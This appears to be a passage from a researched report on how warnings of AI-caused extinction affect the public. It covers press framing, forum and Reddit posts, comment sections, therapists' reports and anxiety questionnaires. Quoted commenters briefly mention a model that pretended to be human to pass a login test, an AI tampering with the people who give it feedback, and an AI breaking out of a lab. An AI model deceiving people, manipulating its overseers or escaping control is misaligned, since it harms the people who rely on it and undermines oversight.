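The comparison accurately places the danger in the next generation of aircraft, as Hubinger placed it in future AI systems. But because the scene takes place before takeoff, readers imagine themselves strapped into a seat and are likely to feel that this flight is in danger. The comparison is also too mild in one way, because a nervous passenger can get off the plane, but nobody can opt out of the risk if somebody else builds superintelligence.

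Axios also wrote that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a drug. That is true of a headache pill, but a patient with a fatal disease may well accept a drug with a one-in-ten chance of killing him, and people who hope AI will cure such diseases would prefer that comparison. By likening AI to something familiar, each comparison suggests to the audience how much risk is reasonable.

News outlets most often compare AI to nuclear weapons. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three newspapers.

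Headlines can change the comparison that a statement makes. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by Hinton, Altman and many others, that called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Independent's headline, which Horváthová analysed, was "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn". The signatories had said that the two dangers deserve similar attention, but not that they are equally large or likely.

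Writers who want to calm their readers also use comparisons. Another of the five articles Horváthová studied was a Guardian opinion piece by Stephen Marche, who two years later wrote a negative review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He compared fear of AI with earlier claims that WeWork would transform commercial property and cryptocurrency would transform banking. If AI is like those, the sensible response is to wait for the excitement to pass.

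Comparisons are easy to count by searching newspaper articles for words such as "nuclear", "Terminator" and "crypto". But these counts can't show whether a comparison is fair, because that depends on facts about AI.

### Who else gets to speak

Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon and Amodei within days of each other, and both thought the danger was real. A viewer who saw only those interviews would have learned little about why other experts doubt it. Critics can reply afterwards, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the industry's promises, did to one of Cooper's segments. But a reply published elsewhere usually reaches fewer people than the programme did, and many of them follow the critic and probably know the counterarguments already.

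The 2023 newspaper articles that Horváthová read relied on the same few people, chiefly Altman, Musk and Hinton, and only Marche's piece really questioned their motives. She cites a study of British coverage in 2018, in which a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Musk.

Long podcasts are more balanced, at least over many episodes. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. A regular listener therefore hears both sides at similar length, while someone who hears a single episode, or a two-second clip from it, hears only one.

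Their examples also show what an audience misses when the dissenter is absent. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, told Fridman that people will have their own AI assistants, which will block manipulative AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argued that new technologies have always prompted countermeasures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, compared permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run without an error for a century or more. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

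Koçak and colleagues found that, throughout the debate on existential risk, guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and rarely about values. A dissenting guest would therefore give viewers reasons they could weigh.

Balanced coverage can also mislead. A producer who invites one guest from each camp may end up with Yudkowsky and someone who thinks the idea of extinction is absurd. Neither would defend a 5% chance, the typical answer in the AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers. After hearing two confident people disagree, viewers might conclude that nobody knows the answer, although a large group of specialists had given a fairly definite one.

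### "Terrified"

Futurism, a technology news site, used the word "terrified" in the headline of a story about a poll. The pollster had asked people how great they thought the risk from AI was. People often think a risk is high without feeling terror, and vice versa. Many smokers, for example, can calmly state their chances of getting lung cancer.

Futurism is not the only outlet that does this. Roe and Perkins cite research which found that headlines are meant to attract attention, even if they mislead readers about the article. But this kind of headline does particular damage to its subject, public opinion, because its readers are part of that public and come away believing that everybody else is terrified. Other writers may then cite the terror as fact without reading the poll.

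Coders who see only headlines cannot tell when a headline has turned an opinion into an emotion, because they never see the article. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to compare the headline of every story about an AI poll over a year or two with the pollster's question. That would take two coders a few weeks.

### Too loud or too quiet

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, is among the best-known critics of sensational coverage. She thinks journalists have passed on the fears of a small movement with too little scrutiny. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* similarly argues that the public is getting a science-fiction version of the AI story, and that dystopian accounts have far outweighed utopian ones. It cites a May 2023 Columbia University study that found early coverage of generative AI went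 to both extremes, and quotes the science writer Matthew Hutson, who says people naturally tend to engage more with threatening news. Nick Diakopoulos, a professor at Northwestern University, told Freethink that the public's understanding of AI was undergoing "Hollywood-ification".

Diakopoulos later co-wrote the studies by Allaham and colleagues, which weaken the broad version of the charge. If existential risk appears in 7% of the articles that report any harm from AI, most newspaper coverage of AI's dangers concerns jobs, deception and privacy. Sanguinetti and Palomo also found that positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after ChatGPT, although the gap narrowed. The narrower charge, that articles that mention extinction are lurid, has more support. One of Horváthová's five articles, from the Daily Mail, asked whether we were creating a monster that would enslave us,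 and called the potential for mass destruction by AI "already here".

Experts were issuing more warnings by the spring of 2023, so even accurate coverage would have used the verb "warn" more often. To show that newspapers sensationalized the warnings, a researcher would have to compare the articles with what the experts said.

The opposite complaint is that news outlets long played down what AI researchers believed. In September 2026, Axios described an online panic among millions of people who had just learned that researchers estimate the odds of human extinction, and noted that the field's most influential figures had been saying such things for years. If the press had conveyed this properly, the discovery would hardly have shocked them.

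Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had three graduate students code 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The newspapers were cautious in tone and focused more on everyday uses and present effects than on speculation about the future. Yudkowsky published his "death with dignity" post in that period.

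Outlets did print the researchers' estimates once they had them. Axios itself had published Amodei's 25% estimate a year before Coxon resigned. If editors were at fault, it was for rarely returning to the subject, since a single article seldom changes what the public thinks is important, and an estimate printed once is easy to miss.

The content analyses can show how often extinction comes up, how strong the language is and whom journalists quote. With a little more work, researchers could also test the complaint that coverage is too mild by collecting articles that quote AI scientists on the future of the technology and recording how many mention the odds those scientists give. Counting articles cannot resolve the main dispute, which is whether the coverage is out of proportion to the danger. Weiss-Blatt and Yudkowsky could agree on every number in the table above and still draw opposite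 conclusions, because she thinks 7% is more than enough for a catastrophe she considers improbable, while he thinks the end of the world is probable and deserves more coverage.

Both complaints can be true. If most articles ignored extinction, and many of the rest mentioned it in dramatic language without explaining it, someone who read the papers in 2023 could have been left both startled and uninformed. That might be why Hubinger's figure surprised so many people three years later, though testing this would require knowing what they had read.

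According to the University of Manchester, Magalhães and Smit also found that the three newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable, though its course was uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. Soares would have reason to agree, because readers who learn from a newspaper that nothing can stop AI will not pay much attention to the "if" in his title.

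## What people wrote in forums and comment sections

People can be frightened by an interview or article about AI without ever writing about it publicly. A few describe their fear in long forum posts, where strangers reply, and some name the interview or estimate that caused it. Many more leave a line or two under an article. The long posts can show how a doom statement came to frighten one person, but the short comments are better evidence of how much other people's reactions varied.

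### Thirty diagnoses

In 2023 a woman who wrote online content for a living asked for help on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post titled *An appeal to people who are smarter than me*. She had tried ChatGPT and begun to fear for her job. Her employer promised at a meeting to keep people in charge of the writing "for now", which did not comfort her, so she tried to learn more about AI. The first thing she found was a media appearance by Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. She wrote that it moved her from "what if AI takes my job" to "what if AI kills me". She then looked for somebody less bleak, but found Yudkowsky's interview on Bankless, which was also bleak.

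At first she thought she had stumbled on a doomsday cult, and she spent a month searching for an article that would say most experts disagreed. She did find lower estimates. The typical answer in the AI Impacts survey was 5%, and in a forecasting contest the superforecasters, people with exceptional prediction records, had put the risk below 1%. But she couldn't reconcile these estimates with the views of experienced researchers who thought extinction was almost inevitable. By the time she posted, she was spending "every free second" looking up the estimates of anyone who sounded credible, skim-reading because she couldn't follow the technical parts. One of the Bankless hosts had compared Yudkowsky to a doctor who is honest about a terminal illness. She felt as if she had seen about thirty doctors, some of whom gave her three years while others found nothing wrong.

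Her friends and family thought the subject was ridiculous, and she admitted that she had worked herself up over worst cases before. She felt paralysed because she could not solve alignment with school maths. It had become extremely hard to make herself save money, look after her mental health or find a job she liked.

Her account is unusually good evidence that doom statements affected somebody, since she names two of them, in order, and describes what followed. She also wrote that she was prone to existential anxiety and tended to fixate on things, so Hinton and Yudkowsky probably did not make her an anxious person, but they gave her something far worse than job loss to be anxious about. Her searching may have kept the fear going, as clinicians say repeatedly seeking reassurance tends to do.

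The replies were kind and varied. A reader with a master's degree in machine learning told her that pessimists spend their time together and reinforce one another's extreme views. Another compared her post to asking a Bible study group for help with thoughts of Hell, since people unconvinced by the arguments for AI risk mostly leave such a forum or keep quiet, and she would hear from the rest. The same reader thought the pessimists had no technical knowledge that the calmer forecasters lacked, and suggested a therapist. Others advised her to replace the general dread with specific questions she could follow, or to limit her research to a fixed time each day.

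Three people told her that AI safety needed people like her. One left an email address, and she wrote to it. Another commenter warned about acting on such numbers. The philosopher William MacAskill had once estimated the total risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about 20%, which almost led the commenter to change careers. MacAskill later lowered his estimate to less than 1%.

She came back to thank everyone, said the replies had helped her think the issue through, and promised to stay. It isn't clear from her post whether she was searching less or saving again. She had found people to talk to, which she lacked at home, but in the place where she was most likely to keep hearing about extinction.

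### Other requests for help

On 24 February 2023, four days after Bankless released its interview with Yudkowsky, a parent asked on Ask MetaFilter, a general advice site, "If you think AGI/superintelligence might be near, how do you deal?" The parent did not mention any interview or researcher, but cited Metaculus, a forecasting website where forecasts at the time were for a weak form of general AI within about four years and superintelligence in 7 to 18 years. A count of anxious posts from the week after the interview would include this one, though the interview may not have prompted it.

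The parent feared extinction, but even a good outcome seemed "dizzying", and the parent could not see how to prepare a child for a future so hard to imagine. The parent asked for ways to get through the day, not for reasons to doubt the forecasts, but several people gave such reasons anyway. One took the media excitement as proof that AI was nonsense, and two suspected that the parent was really afraid of something else, perhaps climate change. The most common advice was to read less, go outside and play with the child. One person shared the fear and had blocked Twitter, LessWrong and Metaculus to cope with it. The parent never reported whether any of the advice helped.

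Members of the two forums gave frightened people very different advice, and neither group could know which would help. Effective Altruism Forum members encouraged one person to engage with the subject, suggesting reading and job boards and offering to chat, while MetaFilter members steered another away from it.

Some regular readers of LessWrong also struggled. In a comment on *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, a layperson who had long followed the forum said they could give a passable account of several alignment problems but still could not tell which experts to believe. The content writer had made much the same complaint after far less reading. Another LessWrong reader had seen a therapist twice about thoughts of AI doom and got only "blank looks", though basic meditation had helped a little.

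*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a list of coping resources updated in April 2023, says that Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post prompted many members of the community to describe their emotional strategies for facing doom. One LessWrong commenter later recalled that the post had been a huge shock. After about 18 months, the commenter still believed that humanity would probably not survive, but the belief had stopped feeling raw and felt like an ordinary fact about the world. This is one of the few accounts of how somebody's reaction changed over time.

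### Three Reddit forums

Two studies have analysed larger numbers of Reddit posts. For *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) read 100 posts about AI in a forum for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition in which unwanted thoughts drive people to repeat acts that bring brief relief. Barkhuff rephrased every quotation so that nobody could trace it to its writer.

In 35 of the 100 posts, people described obsessions about AI, and Barkhuff classed 16 of these as existential. One person who had been reading the news feared that AI would destroy the world, and blamed the news in general without mentioning a researcher. Another in the same group feared that AI would soon copy everything that makes people human, so the 16 are not all about extinction. Barkhuff did not draw the posts at random, sorted them alone, and presents the study as exploratory. It shows that some people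 with OCD have such fears, but not how many do, or whether they would have obsessed over another danger if AI had not been in the news.

Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) studied a larger sample in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*. They collected 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025 on r/AIDangers, where people discuss the threats AI poses, and r/ChatbotAddiction, for people who feel unable to stop talking to chatbots. They used language models to help identify 14 themes in a subset of the posts and then assign each post one main theme. "Alignment, Existential and Agentic Risks" was the main theme of 12.32% of the posts.

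That percentage is less solid than it looks. The posts in their table of themes add up to only 1,185, and the 12.32% is a share of those:

146 ÷ 1,185 ≈ 12.3%

146 ÷ 2,428 ≈ 6.0%

Zhu and colleagues don't explain what happened to the other 1,243 posts. They also don't say how many posts came from each forum, which matters because people in a support group for chatbot addiction have little reason to write about extinction. With more posts from r/AIDangers, the share would almost certainly have been higher, so neither percentage can represent Reddit as a whole.

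They then used a program that estimates how much anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise a text expresses, based on its wording. Posts about addiction and recovery scored highest for sadness and disgust. Fear was higher in two other groups of themes, one of which combined existential risk with privacy. Of the 166 posts in that group, 146 were about alignment or extinction, so the group's score mostly reflects those posts.

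The program responds to words, though, and people can discuss a frightening subject calmly. One post under the existential theme is about how an AI that learns from human feedback might tamper with the people who give it, and includes the phrase "surprising and deeply disturbing paths". Either a worried person or a student fascinated by the problem could have written that.

Another user wrote of being "genuinely terrified" after taking in expert discussion of AI risk. Zhu and colleagues' appendix summarises what appears to be the same post, describing a younger user whose anxiety had grown after exposure to commentary on alignment and extinction. The user panicked about the future, feared for family members and felt that life had lost its meaning. The summary does not identify the experts. Zhu and colleagues include neither the replies nor any later post, so it is unclear how long the panic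 lasted.

They conclude that for some users, particularly younger ones, exposure to speculative talk about AI risk "is sufficient to trigger panic". By their own list of limitations, they cannot draw this conclusion. They say they cannot establish causes, that AI-related distress often occurs alongside other mental health problems, and that Reddit's anonymity hides its users' ages. They also say that language models are no substitute for expert human coders and that people who post may have had more extreme experiences than people who don't. The young user's post is good evidence that one person traced a panic to expert warnings, but the other 145 posts under that theme do not strengthen that evidence.

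### Under the articles

Slashdot's extract from the TIME article in March 2023 drew 352 comments. Most of the highly rated ones are arguments about what AI can do, and hardly any of the prominent ones describe distress. One commenter wrote that these tools only produce text and have no will of their own. Others replied that people were already putting the text into emails, databases and programs, and that one model had pretended to be human to get past a login test. Several thought a ban would bind only the countries that adopted it. One recalled the Chinese emperor who ended Admiral Zheng He's voyages and, in the commenter's view, threw away China's lead.

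Some people joked, mostly about the computers in *WarGames* and *The Terminator*. Others doubted Yudkowsky's motives. One reader who wanted strict regulation of AI still thought that "killing literally everyone" sounded like "an irrational panic attack" or a bid for headlines.

Commenters also expressed fear, but guardedly. One who tried not to be alarmist about technology found it "quite frightening" to think what a rogue AI might do. Other readers gave this comment the top score, which they also gave to the claim that AI has no will. No one in the main discussion mentioned losing sleep or abandoning plans.

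Indifference is the hardest response to find, because people who don't care seldom comment. Weariness is the closest to it. In the thread *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* (2023), on the political debate forum The Motte, people discussed Yudkowsky's appearance on the economics podcast EconTalk. The person who started the discussion mostly agreed with Yudkowsky but called the interview a train wreck. When the host asked why AI would kill everyone, Yudkowsky had asked him to explain why it wouldn't. The listener advised Yudkowsky to prepare a five-minute answer without jargon.

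Another commenter was "fully tired of AI doomerism" and wanted to hear about the "cool and awesome future". Somebody else called the whole thing a grift to attract rich donors. Others joked that Yudkowsky might be a machine from the year 2095, sent back to make opposition to AI look foolish. One person compared him unfavourably with asteroid scientists, who can point to past impacts and test a defence on a small scale. Nearly all of these comments are about how Yudkowsky argues or whether he is right. These people had heard the doom statement many times, so one more interview was unlikely to shock them.

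By 2026, readers of The New York Times sounded more alarmed. *gabrielrecc's shortform*, on LessWrong, used Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to sort the newspaper's reader comments into themes. The model assigned one theme to each comment with at least two upvotes and ranked the themes by their total upvotes. "Existential alarm" ranked first under coverage of the attack on Hugging Face. Commenters on a guest essay by Nate Soares also took extinction seriously, but the pattern was clearer under the news. The newspaper's readers lean left, and a single model did the sorting, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

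In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, an AI safety worker recalls being "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* while helping to make a video about it. The idea that an AI being tested in a laboratory would decide to break out had seemed ridiculous to the writer. The writer put p(doom) at 5% to 15% but did not feel that risk until an incident involving AI agents, which the title calls "the swarm".

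Anyone who reads only discussions of extinction will also overestimate how much the public talks about it. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* examined about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos about AI from 2026. In the largest group of hostile videos, people complained that AI was ruining art and taking artists' work. Extinction, data centres and lost jobs were less prominent.

### Reading fear off a comment

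Axios called the reaction to Coxon's post "an online panic". A study of TikTok food videos suggests that counting frightened comments could be a misleading way to check that description. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (Shin, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) examined videos that call ordinary foods toxic or warn viewers never to eat them. An AI model sorted 97,234 food videos by whether they used fear, and a program labelled the emotions in a sample of 150,000 comments.

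| Emotion in the comments | Under fear videos | Under other food videos |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Disgust | 26.0% | 16.9% |
| Anger | 21.9% | 14.0% |
| Joy | 31.7% | 49.6% |

Per thousand comments, the frightening videos drew about 12 more fearful comments than the other videos did, but 91 more that expressed disgust and 79 more that expressed anger. Much of the anger in the most popular comments was directed at regulators and the food industry. One commenter, whose comment received nearly 24,000 likes, wrote that they no longer knew what to eat. That person may well have been afraid, though they didn't use a word for fear.

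The videos also started arguments. About 14% of replies under the frightening videos corrected a health claim, compared with 4% under the others, and 9% made the alarm worse, compared with 1%. Shin and colleagues connect the anger to a theory in health communication that people who hear about a threat but not how to deal with it tend to become defensive or distrustful. If this also holds for AI, hopeless statements might produce more contempt for the speaker or anger at the companies than visible fear.

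Nobody has shown that the finding by Shin and colleagues holds for AI. Viewers can decide not to buy a snack, but they have no such choice about superintelligence. The study also had weaknesses. No person checked the emotion labels, and the difference in negative comments shrank and lost statistical significance when the researchers compared videos by the same creator, so some of it may come from who makes such videos. Still, jokes about *The Terminator* on Slashdot do not prove that their writers felt safe, and the fear scores on r/AIDangers do not prove that everyone who wrote about extinction was afraid.

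### "Cult of despair"

Two well-known AI researchers have accused people who predict doom from AI of harming their audience. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called them "apocalyptic cults". He said their prophecies convince people that nothing can be done, and that "pessimists just get depressed and give up". François Chollet, then at Google, sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were certain AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years. Others had stopped because they expected AI to bring abundance, and he thought both beliefs drove normal people to crazy behaviour. The Decoder covered the two researchers' remarks under the headline *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*.

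A Twitter user had prompted both comments by sharing messages from the Discord server of PauseAI, a movement that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. One member described "months of grief", and another described six months of panic "to save my family". A third had trouble sleeping, eating and focusing, and a fourth felt very anxious and close to depression. The Twitter user regarded these people as victims of a "malicious ideology", said the aim was not to mock them, and acknowledged that the warnings did not affect everyone in the group equally. One member had reminded the others that experts are wrong all the time.

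The messages are good evidence that some people who believe the warnings suffer badly, but poor evidence that such people give up, because the people who wrote them had joined a campaign. Someone who had stopped trying would be much less likely to be in its chat server. The content writer on the Effective Altruism Forum fits LeCun's description better, because she felt paralysed and could not bring herself to save money. Even she wrote a long post asking for a way out of that state.

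The word "cult" is harder to justify. It was also the content writer's first impression, but when she described her fears on a forum where many people take AI risk very seriously, several members told her to doubt the pessimists. If people who find the arguments unconvincing lose interest and leave, those who remain will sound more and more alike without anyone enforcing a belief, and a newcomer may mistake their agreement for the opinion of experts in general.

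*Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, an essay on LessWrong, compares extreme fear of AI with paranoid personality disorder, OCD and the grandiosity of mania, and suggests that researchers seeking funding may exaggerate. It recommends that anxious people avoid forums where apocalyptic scenarios reinforce themselves and set aside 15 to 30 minutes a day for worry. It offers no cases or survey data to support the diagnoses. The one long reply came from a reader who was not an "AI doomer by any stretch" but pointed out that societies such as Rome and the Maya had collapsed. The reader added that AI might cause great suffering just by disrupting American politics so badly that the country stopped protecting trade from pirates. Even a correct diagnosis would not settle whether AI is dangerous, because an anxious person can be right about a danger.

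LeCun accepts part of this, saying that nobody should dismiss a risk just because it causes fear, and that fear can focus people's energy on finding solutions. Yudkowsky made a similar judgement in 2022, when he chose to speak plainly although he expected some people to react badly. They disagree mainly about whether the warning is true. The grief on the Discord server did no good if LeCun is right that the danger is manageable, but if Yudkowsky is right, it was part of the harm that came with warning people in time.

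Other writers who take the danger seriously have tried to limit that harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, told readers not to take on heavy debt or sacrifice their future for a few good years. Even if the shortest forecasts he had seen were right, he wrote, they would live long enough to regret it. He also warned that people who stake too much on doom find it hard to admit a mistake, and he advised against burnout and existential angst. His advice would have suited the people Chollet heard from, whether or not they were right about AI.

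PauseAI's campaigners instead try to give frightened people something to do. One longtime volunteer, who thinks everyone will probably die soon, tells every newcomer that action is the antidote to anxiety. But the volunteer tells anyone in an acute crisis to stop and get well first, because others will carry on the work.

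## What therapists and clinical researchers report

The LessWrong reader who took thoughts of AI doom to a therapist got only blank looks. By the autumn of 2026, some American therapists said clients regularly brought up AI, and a psychiatrist had published advice on assessing and treating distress about AI. A therapist can sometimes see how a fear fits into a client's life and whether the client was anxious before hearing any warning. But none of the therapists reporters quoted that autumn said how many clients had raised AI, and most of the worries they described were about work.

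### What clients talk about

Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist with more than 17 years' experience, told The New York Times in October 2026 that fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* summarised the article in English, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* carried a fuller version in Arabic. Most of Thompson's clients are high achievers in the technology industry. They worry about their careers and about humanity's future, which the newspaper connected to Coxon's warning the month before. Thompson said she had "never seen an existential threat like this".

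The other two clinicians in the article talked mostly about other reactions to AI. Rachel Wood, a therapist in Colorado Springs, described clients who grieve over the speed of a change they cannot reverse and wonder what they still have to offer. Yuxin Sun, a psychologist in Seattle, said some of her clients are very enthusiastic about AI. Others include software engineers who now have AI write their code and miss the most interesting part of the job, and parents who fear their children will stop thinking critically.

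AI researchers use "existential risk" to mean extinction or something comparable, while therapists call a fear existential when it concerns meaning, identity or death in general. Sun traced her clients' existential dread to a lost sense of control and meaning. Tracy Foose, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, felt a kind of existential terror when she learned that companies could copy her face and voice so well that even she might believe the resulting video. A reader who had just watched Coxon on television could easily think both remarks were about the end of the world.

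The ambiguity also affects a figure in the Times article. Wood recently ran a workshop for psychologists in Oregon and asked whether their clients raised existential concerns about AI. About half said yes. This is a share of therapists, which can be very different from the share of clients. Suppose 20 therapists attended, each with 25 clients, and ten of them had heard the concern:

if each of the ten heard it from one client: 10 ÷ 500 = 2% of clients

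if each of the ten heard it from every client: 250 ÷ 500 = 50% of clients

The Week predicted that the number of anxious clients would probably rise exponentially, although nobody had counted them to begin with.

The clearest evidence about doom statements in the article comes from a patient, a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire who has OCD. She thought about AI almost constantly for several days after reading the latest forecasts of doom and learning that people were using image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. She compared the worry to a thorn in her shoe. She named both as triggers and already had the disorder, so the forecasts helped to set off an episode in somebody prone to them.

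Jenny and Justin Matthews, two therapists in Minnesota, said after Coxon's resignation that more of their clients were anxious about AI. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) began with Coxon, and it was the reporter who linked the clients' anxiety to predictions that AI could end humanity. Justin Matthews thought much of the anxiety came from uncertainty about the job market, and two college students the reporter interviewed mentioned privacy and people's reliance on AI.

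A Washington Post report from about a week after Coxon's post, summarised in Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026), gives a similar picture. It quoted Foose as well as Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association, who said that people who lose their jobs may also lose their sense of purpose, and Thea Gallagher of New York University, who said that people fear scams and fakes. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford's annual AI Index, thought most of the distress was about the present.

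Therapists had described similar worries before September. In January 2026, CNBC quoted a New York psychologist who most often heard the fear of becoming useless, according to Mediafax's *Munca în era AI*. In an older Scientific American article, *‘AI Anxiety’ Is on the Rise*, a psychologist near Washington said her clients worried about privacy, jobs, students cheating and humanity becoming obsolete.

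| Report | Clinicians quoted by name | Main worries | Did clinicians describe clients' fear for humanity's survival or future? | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, January 2026 | three | lost jobs, becoming useless | no | none |
| Washington Post, September 2026 | three | jobs, identity, fakes | no | none |
| CBS News, September 2026 | two | the job market | no | none, only "increased" |
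| New York Times, October 2026 | three | careers, loss of purpose, children's thinking | yes, one | none, only "about half" of the therapists at a workshop |

More clients may worry about extinction than the table suggests, since short articles include only a few remarks from each therapist. Reporters looking for AI anxiety after Coxon's post may also have found the therapists who saw the most of it.

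### A psychiatric account

A month before Coxon resigned, a medical journal published a review of the research on AI anxiety. Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, concluded that it is not a separate psychiatric diagnosis. Jo, a psychiatrist at Yeungnam University College of Medicine in South Korea, regards it as a stress response that can worsen existing vulnerabilities and bring on symptoms of anxiety, depression or OCD. This is a narrative review, in which the author selects and interprets studies without pooling their results, so its categories are a proposal for clinicians to try out. Jo divides AI anxiety into five kinds:

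- fear of being unable to learn the technology or keep up with it;
- fear of losing a job or a role, and with it a sense of worth;
- distrust of systems that monitor people or make decisions nobody can explain;
- unease about machines that seem to have feelings or judgement, which blurs the line between them and people;
- existential and catastrophic fear that AI threatens human survival or the safety of future society.

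Doom statements are most relevant to existential anxiety about AI. Jo writes that this fear does not come only from using AI, and that imagined scenarios, public debates, media accounts and warnings from prominent experts may also strengthen it. But Jo's review describes no study in which patients got worse after hearing a warning. Most of the research it covers questioned people only once, which cannot establish what caused their anxiety.

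One fear can also lead to another. Jo suggests that distrust of AI systems can grow into fear for the survival of society. The content writer on the Effective Altruism Forum feared first for her job and then for her life, so a therapist who heard only about extinction might miss that her fear began with her job.

Jo also reports a theory by Li and Huang about how people come to fear AI. They may have had a bad experience with it themselves, seen or heard about it harming somebody else, or learned of its dangers from the media. Some cannot recall any experience behind the fear, which seems to come from uncertainty about AI. Nobody has lived through an extinction, so doom statements mostly frighten people by giving them information. That is how the young Reddit user in the study by Zhu and colleagues came to panic. The woman in New Hampshire had read forecasts and also heard about harm to other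 people, and Coxon combined the two when he cited the attack on Hugging Face as evidence for his warning. The theory does not predict how many of the people who hear a warning will become afraid.

Public talk about AI might also unsettle people in a vaguer way. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) imagine a household that hardly uses chatbots but hears about AI scams and new robot companions, and reads sober newspapers whose headlines sound like science fiction. They suggest that its members may become less sure what counts as a mind or as evidence, and may feel on the threshold of a huge change. Pollak and Morrin are psychiatrists at King's College London, and Shanahan is at Imperial College London. They offer this as a hypothesis, not a diagnosis, and it is more about people's grip on reality than about extinction.

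### Reasonable worry and disorder

Jo asks clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear rests on realistic risks or has become persistently out of proportion to the actual threat. They should also check whether the patient can still test beliefs against reality, since some people develop fixed ideas that AI is watching or controlling them. Clinicians then look at the consequences, such as poor sleep, worse performance at work or school, withdrawal from other people and suicidal thoughts. Standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression help measure the severity of symptoms.

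Therapists can often judge whether a fear is proportionate to the risk because they know, for example, roughly how often planes crash. To judge a fear of extinction the same way, a therapist would have to know how dangerous superintelligence is. MIRI's leaders put the risk above 90% if governments do not act, while the superforecasters put it below 1%. A patient who believes the chance is 10% is therefore underestimating the danger by MIRI's figure and greatly overestimating it by the superforecasters'.

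The effects of a belief about AI risk are easier to judge than the belief itself. Suppose one man thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone, but he sleeps well, goes to work and sees his friends. Another puts the chance at 1% and has not slept properly for a month. The second man needs help more, although most people would find his belief less extreme. Jenny Matthews made a similar distinction when she said that concern is reasonable and that she asks when it is "consuming day-to-day".

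Many people who say they have AI anxiety would not count as ill by that test. *‘I think I have AI anxiety’* (Blashki, 2026) describes a patient who said almost those words with a half-smile. The patient was not having panic attacks or describing clinical anxiety, but felt a persistent unease that Blashki, a medical academic in Melbourne, thought many people shared.

### What the questionnaires measure

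Researchers usually measure AI anxiety with the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale. People rate their agreement with 21 statements from 1 to 7, for a total score of 21 to 147. Eight statements are about fear of learning to use AI. Six are about AI replacing people or making them lazy and dependent. Four are about misuse, unspecified problems, loss of control and robots that act on their own, and three are about humanlike machines that seem creepy or intimidating. None mentions extinction. The closest are that AI might get out of control and malfunction, and that it might make robots independent.

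Hajek, Zwar and colleagues gave a German version of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale to 3,270 adults aged 18 to 74 in January 2025 (*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, 2025). The mean score was 69.6, or about 3.3 per statement, slightly on the "disagree" side of the neutral 4. Scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32.6. Women, older people, retired people and people with little education had some of the highest averages.

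Someone whose only fear is extinction would look relaxed on this scale. Suppose she strongly agrees that AI could replace people, cause various problems, get out of control and make robots independent, and strongly disagrees with everything else:

(4 × 7) + (17 × 1) = 45

That is well below the German mean. A man who has never heard of Yudkowsky, but strongly agrees with all eight statements about learning AI and is neutral on the rest, scores far higher:

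(8 × 7) + (13 × 4) = 108

Researchers using this scale could therefore miss a large rise in fear of extinction, or attribute a rise in scores to the warnings when new software at work caused it.

Hajek and colleagues found that people with higher scores tended to have more symptoms of anxiety (a correlation of 0.34) and depression (0.32). These links are moderate, with the AI score accounting for roughly 12% of the variation in general anxiety. The correlations cannot show whether AI made people anxious or anxious people were more likely to fear AI. The survey company filled quotas for age, sex and region, but respondents volunteered, so they may differ from other Germans in ways the quotas do not capture.

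Other questionnaires cover AI doom more directly. The one used in *The darker side of positive AI attitudes* has five statements, including "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind". Researchers add the answer to those for two others, about fearing AI and about job losses, to get a single fear score. But someone can agree with the prediction without being afraid, and the combined score doesn't show how many people agreed with it. Li and Huang's eight categories of AI anxiety include one for existential risk.

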